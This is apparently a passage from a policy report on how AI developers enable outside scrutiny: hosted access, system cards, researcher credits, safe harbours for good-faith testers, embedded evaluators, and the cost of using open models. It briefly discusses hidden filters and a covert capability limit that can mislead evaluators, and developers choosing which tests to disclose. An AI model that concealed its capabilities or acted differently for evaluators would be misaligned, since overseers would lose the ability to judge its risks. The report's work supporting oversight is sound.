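### What researchers lose with hosted access

Researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the provider has retired it, and an update or a change to the model's instructions can have the same effect. All 13 companies in the index published a log of changes, but six had no public procedure for numbering and retiring versions. Researchers can learn from a change log that a model is different, but they can't use the log to recover the old version.

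When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, outside studies of the model had to stop for 19 days. Permanent retirement is worse because nobody can then check published findings about the model, including findings that it was dangerous. Developers could reduce this loss by keeping retired models available to approved researchers or by depositing the weights with a trusted archive.

Hosting also makes it harder for researchers to know what they are testing. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide layers on top of the model, such as a content filter, which can mislead users about what the model can do. Fable 5 at least shows a notice when another model answers, so a careful researcher can discard those results. The covert limit it launched with would have been much harder to detect, and could have spoiled a study of how well the model does AI research.

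Deep audits usually require more than querying the model. An auditor who has the weights can look for the internal causes of a behaviour, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it still behaves well. An auditor with only an account may see the model refuse 1,000 dangerous requests but cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge, has learned to decline or is behind an effective filter. How dangerous a leak of the weights would be depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

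### System cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic published a 244-page card for Mythos Preview even though it did not offer the model to the public. Governments, competitors and defenders learned from it what kind of model now existed. The card also committed Anthropic to claims that later evidence could contradict.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It admitted some uncertainty about this judgment and described the model's general safety results as mixed. These admissions are more believable than the company's praise for its own safeguards because a company gains little by inventing them.

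Customers can repeat some of the tests on Fable 5.1, but hardly anyone outside the selected organisations and official testers could repeat any on Mythos Preview. Readers of either model's card also have to trust that the company tried hard to draw out dangerous behaviour, left out no embarrassing test and examined the version it deployed. Even a long card can leave readers surprised, as happened when researchers learned of Fable 5's covert limit, which Anthropic had disclosed in writing.

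### Researchers, testers and resident evaluators

Developers can give researchers free use of a model or deeper access than customers get. Five of the 13 companies in the index had a public scheme for free API credits: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone special access and roughly how many people had it. Credits let researchers test a model's behaviour with questions the developer did not choose. But the developer still chooses the researchers and can turn down its critics unnoticed. Publishing the number of applications and the reasons for refusals would make that harder.

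Legal protection for good-faith testing, often called a safe harbour, is a promise not to sue or ban people who look for flaws responsibly. Its advantage is that testers do not need to be on the company's list. They can check whether safeguards withstand an attack, but not how the safeguards work. The index's seven questions on monitoring after release included whether the company disclosed its policy on legal action against such testers, how outsiders could report flaws, and whether it disclosed incidents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven.

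A safe harbour for good-faith testing places little burden on a developer, but if the developer decides what counts as good faith, it could withdraw the protection after an embarrassing discovery. The safe harbour is also of almost no use for the most restricted systems, because people without accounts cannot test them.

Evaluators working inside a company, as OpenAI has arranged with METR and three other organisations, can see what the other substitutes leave hidden. With enough access, they could compare a system card with the original test records, ask staff which results the company left out, and confirm that the deployed model is the one the company tested. The public then has to trust the evaluators, who depend on the company for access. Anthropic wrote in its September system card that METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's own view of how far the model could automate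 AI research. Readers would learn more from a separate report in which the evaluator stated its findings, what it asked to see and what the company refused to show.

### When people cannot use what is published

Some critics reply that formal openness achieves less than its supporters expect. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the resources and skills to use it and whether it suits their needs. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision and with its longest inputs took 12 specialised processors, which cost about $300,000 before servers and electricity. Sending 100 million tokens to the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $300, plus a charge for the answers. Anyone who needs only a model's answers may therefore find the closed model easier to study.

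Using published models and data takes tools and skill as well as money. In a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named computing costs as a major challenge with open models, and 23% named the complexity of running them. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach actual use, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no reason to exaggerate this weakness. With training data, skill may be scarcer than hardware. The Pile, an open dataset of about 1.3 terabytes, fits on an ordinary disk, but few tools exist for examining collections of that size.

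These obstacles limit how many people benefit directly from publication, but even one university laboratory with the right machines can examine a model's weights and publish what it finds for everyone else. Smaller versions of large models can run on a personal computer, and governments can pay for shared machines. Nobel and colleagues discuss one such American proposal, the National AI Research Resource, but warn that the money could strengthen the big cloud companies if the government merely rents computers from them.

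Even plain documents can be hard to use. For six of the companies in the index, the researchers searched for public information and also had an AI agent search for it. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 out of 100 questions per company, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed on eight. If specialists miss that much, a journalist or a hospital's buyer will miss more. Developers could make the information much easier to find by publishing the same items in the same order for every model.
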